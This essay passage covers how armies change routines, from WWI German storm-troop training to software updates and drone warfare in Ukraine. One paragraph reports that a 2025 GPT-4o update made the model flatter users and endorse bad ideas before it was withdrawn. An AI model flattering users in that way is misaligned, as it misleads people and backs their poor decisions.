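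These views conflict less than they seem to, because an army's average performance can rise while individual divisions get worse. A division that replaced most of its men in a year might easily have done so. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from learning, because by 1918 the Allies also had far more guns and shells, and the German army was exhausted. Marble finds that the British used their artillery coherently only in the last months of the war, when they finally had enough of it. Fox's account fits the evidence of uneven training better than a steady learning curve does, but both sides agree that the British army of 1918 fought much better than the army of July 1916.

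### What it took to change a routine

The successful changes began when reports of failure reached someone who could act on them. Officers had to believe they could make such reports safely, and Falkenhayn had undermined that belief by dismissing officers. The army then had to change its training, equipment and chain of command to match the new written procedures. It also had to keep comparing the results with what it had expected, which Nivelle failed to do.

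To change their routines, armies also needed several methods to compare. The German storm troops are the clearest case. An experimental unit of engineers failed in its first attack in 1915. Captain Willy Rohr took over the unit that August and tried small groups of men armed with grenades, machine guns and flamethrowers. Neighboring units saw the results and asked him to teach them, and he held his first course in December. By the end of 1916 the high command was using storm battalions to train the rest of the army.

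Suppose any new method has a 5 percent chance of being a real improvement. If 20 units each try a different one, the chance that at least one finds an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If all 20 try the same one, the chance is 5 percent. But when each unit tries a different method, most are using one that does not help, and some will lose men because of it.

### Software updates as new routines

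If AI carries out part of a routine, an army can change that part by updating the software. AI could also read thousands of combat reports overnight and point out a failure that several units share. Kuhl complained that nothing his army tried had reduced the paperwork of collecting lessons, and AI would probably help a great deal. It could not detect a failure that officers had left out of their reports, although automatic logs from drones and guns might reveal it.

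An update can reach every unit in minutes, and any error in it spreads just as fast. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days.

OpenAI had a different kind of failure with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Some expert testers, who were in much the same position as Kuhl's front-line officers, had said beforehand that the model seemed slightly off. The company gave more weight to its numerical tests and a trial with users, which had looked good. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

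An army can limit the damage from a flawed update by sending it to a few units first. Suppose a flaw has a 10 percent chance of showing up in any one unit on any one day. If five units try the update for three days, the chance of catching the flaw is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 percent, and only those five units have been at risk. The other units keep the old version for three more days, which could be dangerous if the enemy has just found a way to defeat it.

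A crew that has learned when to distrust one version of its software may trust the next version at the wrong moments, because updating the software does not retrain the crew. The British had a similar problem in 1918, when they had the German documents without the training that German soldiers had received.

One model advising every unit could also reduce local variation, and a captain like Rohr might never get the chance to fail and try again. Developers could counter this by giving units different versions and comparing the results. The army would then have to accept that some units were getting worse advice, and the commanders of those units would probably object.

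### Adaptation in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best current evidence on how quickly armies can change their routines with software. In June 2025 the British government said that Ukrainian drone technology advanced one step every six weeks on average. It is unclear what counts as a step, but if the figure is roughly right, the German revision of 1916–17 took about as long as five steps. A three-day trial would take up 7 percent of each six-week period.

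Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the operators and the part of the front. Radio jamming was one important reason. Ukrainian units often buy or modify their own drones, and can change a radio frequency or a piece of software without waiting for the defense ministry. Individual units can therefore learn quickly, but a fix that one brigade finds may take a long time to reach another.

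Some changes depend more on manufacturing than on software. A drone that trails a fiber-optic cable has no radio link to jam. Russia used many of these drones against Ukrainian supply roads in the Kursk region early in 2025, while Ukraine was still increasing its own production. Ukrainian units needed cable to field such drones, and they also had to put up nets over roads, which took labor and materials.

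Russia has also become better at spreading lessons. Its Rubicon center, founded in 2024, develops methods in combat with its own drone units and teaches them to other units, much as Rohr's battalion did. *How Russia Recovered* (2025), by Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment, describes a wider system that passes combat experience among soldiers, manufacturers and universities. Ukraine has tried to pool its experience too. In January 2026 its defense-technology agency, Brave1, and the American company Palantir announced a secure "Dataroom" where developers can train AI on battlefield data, starting with tools to intercept drones.

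Both armies have also lost communications because they depended on one central system. On 24 July 2025 a failure in the internal software of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, cut connections around the world for about two and a half hours. The head of Ukraine's drone forces said the service was down along the entire front. In early February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government restricted service in Ukraine to registered terminals, because Russian forces had been using Starlink to control drones. Many Russian units lost their connections almost at once, as did some Ukrainian units that had bought their own terminals and not yet registered them.
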